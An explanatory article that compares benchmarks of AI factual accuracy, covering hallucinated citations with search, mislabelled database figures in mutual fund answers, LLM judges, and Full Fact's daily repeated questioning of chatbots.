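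Search also helps with longer replies. OpenAI tested five of its GPT-5-era models with browsing on and found hallucination rates of 1.0% to 5.7% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. With browsing off, the rates were 3.7% to 37.7% on the same prompts, for a slightly larger group of models. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, search tools also improved results on a test that Google built. A Google model ranks first on that test, and Hacks/Hackers would like researchers without ties to any AI company to repeat the work.

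### Real sources, unsupported details

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult when models can search. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony that a man accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. After each of the model's first two replies, a second model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

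For the first three subjects, a program picks out individual claims and searches for the source that the model cited for each. If the program finds that the source does not exist or does not support the claim, the claim counts as a hallucination. The program can read whole web pages and PDFs, whereas an older method used only search engine snippets.

In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real and was cited correctly, but OpenAI required the test's questions to have answers that don't change over time. Someone who checked only that the paper was real would have accepted the claim.

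To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 starting questions from each of these three subjects and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, they checked all 600 replies and counted a whole reply as a hallucination if it contained even one invented package, function or installation command. The overall average therefore combines the share of claims that were hallucinated in three subjects with the share of replies that contained a hallucination in programming.

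They tested two models both with and without search. The table gives the hallucination rates they published in February 2026.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
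| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered six of the eight rates, mostly by a lot, and raised two. The two increases give a little support to the idea that search can make a model hallucinate more, but both could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's legal rate rose by 2.1 points, with a typical sampling error of about 1.7 points, and Claude's programming rate rose by 3.3 points, with a typical error of about 2.6. These error estimates assume that all the claims are unrelated. Claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so the real errors are probably larger. The 2.1-point increase is also small compared with how much GPT-5.2's legal rate without search varied with reasoning effort, from 28.8% at low to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

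Search removed most faulty references. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search on, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this problem to PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so Claude's lower rate of unsupported claims may partly reflect sources that were easier to read.

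A true claim counts as a hallucination here if the model cites the wrong paper for it, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false. A SimpleQA grader wouldn't check the citation. The automatic judge also makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims from ten replies, it agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content checks. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content checks, and the work took them about ten hours, which shows how much harder it is to grade a cited claim than a date.

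Follow-up questions can show whether errors carry over from one reply to the next, which a single question can't. In the subjects that required citations, models hallucinated more in later replies, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later. Fan and colleagues think that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. In programming, the hallucination rate fell, perhaps because the conversations moved from broad requests to small fixes. The conversations had only three replies, so the results don't show how errors build up in much longer ones.

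### How well closed-book scores predict these results

Three models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA were also tested on HalluHard without search. The settings may have differed between the two tests, and GPT-5's HalluHard result is for its reasoning version.

| Model | Accuracy on SimpleQA | Hallucination rate on HalluHard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 64.8% |
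| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 60.0% |

Gemini answered nearly twice as many SimpleQA questions correctly as Claude but had a slightly higher hallucination rate on HalluHard. Its better recall of facts such as album certifications and founding dates seems to have helped little with citing case law.

A low closed-book hallucination rate may not carry over either. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was about a third of GPT-5's. On HalluHard, Haiku's rate was higher, at 79.5% compared with 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking. Haiku's rate on AA-Omniscience was low because it declined questions, and a model has less opportunity to decline when asked for a detailed, cited explanation. This comparison covers only a few models, but it shows that a large lead on one kind of test can disappear on another.

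Fan and colleagues found more direct evidence in a side experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about invented paintings and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained much more often on these questions than in their long replies. A tester who used only short questions would have overestimated how cautious the models were in long replies.

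The models also declined questions about invented works more often than questions about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real work leaves enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess, but too few to support a correct answer. If so, a good score on questions about nonexistent things is weak evidence of how a model performs in the cases where models most often fabricate.

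### A real figure for the wrong quantity

An assistant that gets its figures from a database still has to work out what they mean. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, tested this with questions about Indian mutual funds. In one case, GPT-4.1 had to give the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. A lookup tool returned a record for the category "Equity" with a "growth" field of 84,955. GPT-4.1 reported that value as a net inflow of Rs. 84,955 crore (a crore is 10 million).

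That number was the month's change in the funds' total assets, which also depends on market movements. The actual net inflow was Rs. 29,329 crore, so the answer was 2.9 times the correct figure. Yadav and colleagues call this kind of error *frame collapse*, in which the model settles on one interpretation without establishing that it is correct or telling the user. They distinguish it from hallucination because the figure is real. But GPT-4.1 still made up the connection between the figure and the question, since nothing in the record identified 84,955 as the net inflow.

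The experiment used 22 questions, each with one precise wording and two vague ones. The models received no data, a single record with an unclear field name, or a set of clearly labelled records. Yadav and colleagues compared results on the 14 questions for which the single record held something other than the requested figure. Across three models, 96 of 126 answers were wrong with the single record, compared with 7 of 126 with the labelled set. When the question was precisely worded and the models had the single record, 26 of 42 answers presented the wrong figure under the name the user had used.

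All three models were fairly old, so the researchers repeated the single-record test on five others. Four each gave wrong answers 99 to 113 times out of 126. GPT-6.1 Sol did so 38 times and usually pointed out the gap or asked the user a question.

In a further test on three small models, giving the fields clearer names cut mislabelled answers from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record was about a different company, fund or method. When the record held a quantity closely related to the one requested, as with asset growth and net inflow, the number fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72. The models seem to have taken the label from the user's question even when the field name contradicted it.

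A common safeguard is to check that every number in an answer appears in the source. A program that looked for 84,955 in the record would find it and approve the answer. Yadav and colleagues tested a more capable check, in which GPT-6.1 Sol judged answers that models had given from single records. These included 61 acceptable answers and 96 wrong ones, 44 of which were mislabelled figures.

| What the judge received | Mislabelled figures it identified (of 44) | Wrong answers it passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers it rejected (of 61) |
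|---|---|---|---|
| The question and its intended meaning | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| The same, plus the data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| The same, plus the data and a definition of each field | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| The question, data and definitions, but not the intended meaning | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Seeing the data made the judge worse at rejecting wrong answers. It passed 43 of them with the data and 18 without, presumably because the numbers in the answers matched the data. Adding definitions of the fields fixed this, but only when the judge also had the user's intended meaning, which isn't available in ordinary use. In the last row, all 42 wrong answers that the judge passed came from vague questions, where the model had used one of several possible meanings without indicating which.

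For example, the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has at least two correct answers. Over the same three years, the version sold directly to investors returned 14.72% a year and the version sold through distributors returned 13.97%, but only one figure applies to a particular investor. A closed-book test would exclude this question as ambiguous, which makes the answer key more reliable but removes a difficulty that users face.

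The researchers also tried a prompt that made a small model, gpt-oss-20b, compare the question with the meaning of each field before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but the model asked the user for clarification 33 times instead of once, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Like abstention, asking for clarification prevents errors but is less convenient for the user.

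Yadav and colleagues wanted to show how these errors happen, not how common they are, and chose records that would expose the problem. Language models did most of the marking, but a person with financial training re-marked 50 answers and mostly agreed with them about which were wrong. The 76% error rate (96 out of 126) is therefore good evidence that the failure exists, but it is a poor estimate of how often someone who asks about a fund would encounter it.

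### The same questions every day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a 2026 project by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For ten weeks, its staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day. They marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 of these questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged the answers on factual accuracy, consistency, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current the information was, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

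The results were mixed. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims in an earlier trial, but the two exercises had different aims, so comparing them doesn't measure progress.

Some chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. These were the most common problems, and they differ from the invented dates of a closed-book test. The misapplied rules resemble the mutual fund errors, because the rule is real but may not apply to the person asking. Full Fact also found inconsistent use of sources, a few clear contradictions over time, and one case in which a model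 stopped giving a coherent answer.

Asking a question every day can reveal errors that asking once would miss. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on six days out of seven, a tester who asks once has only a one in seven chance of seeing an error. Asking daily for ten weeks gives 70 answers per question. If the chatbot is right 86% of the time and its answers are independent, the accuracy measured from those 70 answers will typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

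However, testing on more days doesn't make up for having few questions. If the 22 questions were a random sample and a model was reliable on half of them, the typical error in that share would be about 11 percentage points. Full Fact also chose the questions for their public importance, so they don't represent everything people ask or obscure facts in general.

A change in a chatbot's answer from one day to the next is also harder to interpret than disagreement among ten answers from a fixed model. The chatbot may have been guessing, its developer may have updated it, it may have found a different page, or the correct answer may have changed. A wrong rule misleads the user whatever the cause, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

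### Why keep both kinds of test

The closer a test comes to ordinary use, the more possible causes each error has.

| Test | What the model can draw on | What can produce a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA without search | Its memory | A missing or misremembered fact, or a fault in the key or grading |
| Fan and colleagues, with search | Memory, web pages and its earlier replies | Also a missed or misread page, a wrong citation or a repeated mistake |
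| Yadav and colleagues, single record | One real figure with an unclear name | Mainly a wrong match between the figure and the question |
| Full Fact | Whatever the chatbot has that day | Potentially any of these, as well as changes to the product or the facts |

Closed-book tests are worth keeping because they isolate memory, which still matters when a model can search. An agent that writes a long report may make hundreds of factual statements. Checking every one would be slow and expensive, so the agent has to write some from memory and choose which to check. It also relies on memory to choose search terms and to notice when a page looks wrong.

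Having a tool doesn't ensure that a model uses it. In Bronder's experiment with incomplete tables, Qwen3-32B skipped the lookup about a third of the time. Yadav and colleagues saw similar behavior in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they selected because it had failed in earlier trials. The model had to calculate how much an investor would receive from selling a fund, which depends on whether the investor lives in India. It looked up this fact in 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description merely mentioned it, and in all 10 when the system required it.

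Even when the model looked up the fact, it didn't always answer correctly. In another set of 15 runs, it found each time that the investor lived abroad, but 14 times it repeated a tool's figure for someone living in India. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, looked up what they needed without prompting and were right in all 20 of their runs.

A simple calculation shows how memory and reading combine. Suppose an agent has to make 100 statements and has learned the facts behind 80 of them. For each of the other 20, it either invents something or looks the fact up. The table compares an agent that invents something in 60% of these cases with one that does so in 5%, assuming that every invention is wrong.

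| Share of looked-up facts it gets wrong | False statements, invents 60% | False statements, invents 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1 |
| 10% | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 16 | 10.5 |

If the agents read their sources well, nearly all the difference between them comes from how often they invent answers, so a closed-book test is informative. But even the cautious agent makes more than ten false statements if half of what it looks up is wrong, and a closed-book test would not predict most of them. The calculation also assumes that a model that abstains on a test will search when it can. This is plausible, but models abstain less in long replies than on short questions, which is a reason to doubt it.

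A tester can separate these causes by having the model answer the same questions from memory, with search, and with the correct page supplied. Suppose a model gets 40% wrong from memory, 10% with search and 3% with the page. About 7 of the 10 percentage points of error with search then come from failing to find or choose the right page, and 3 from misreading it or misunderstanding the question. The split is approximate, because a model may ignore a page when it already has an answer in memory. The tester should also record whether the model searched, since a correct answer given with search available may still have come from memory.
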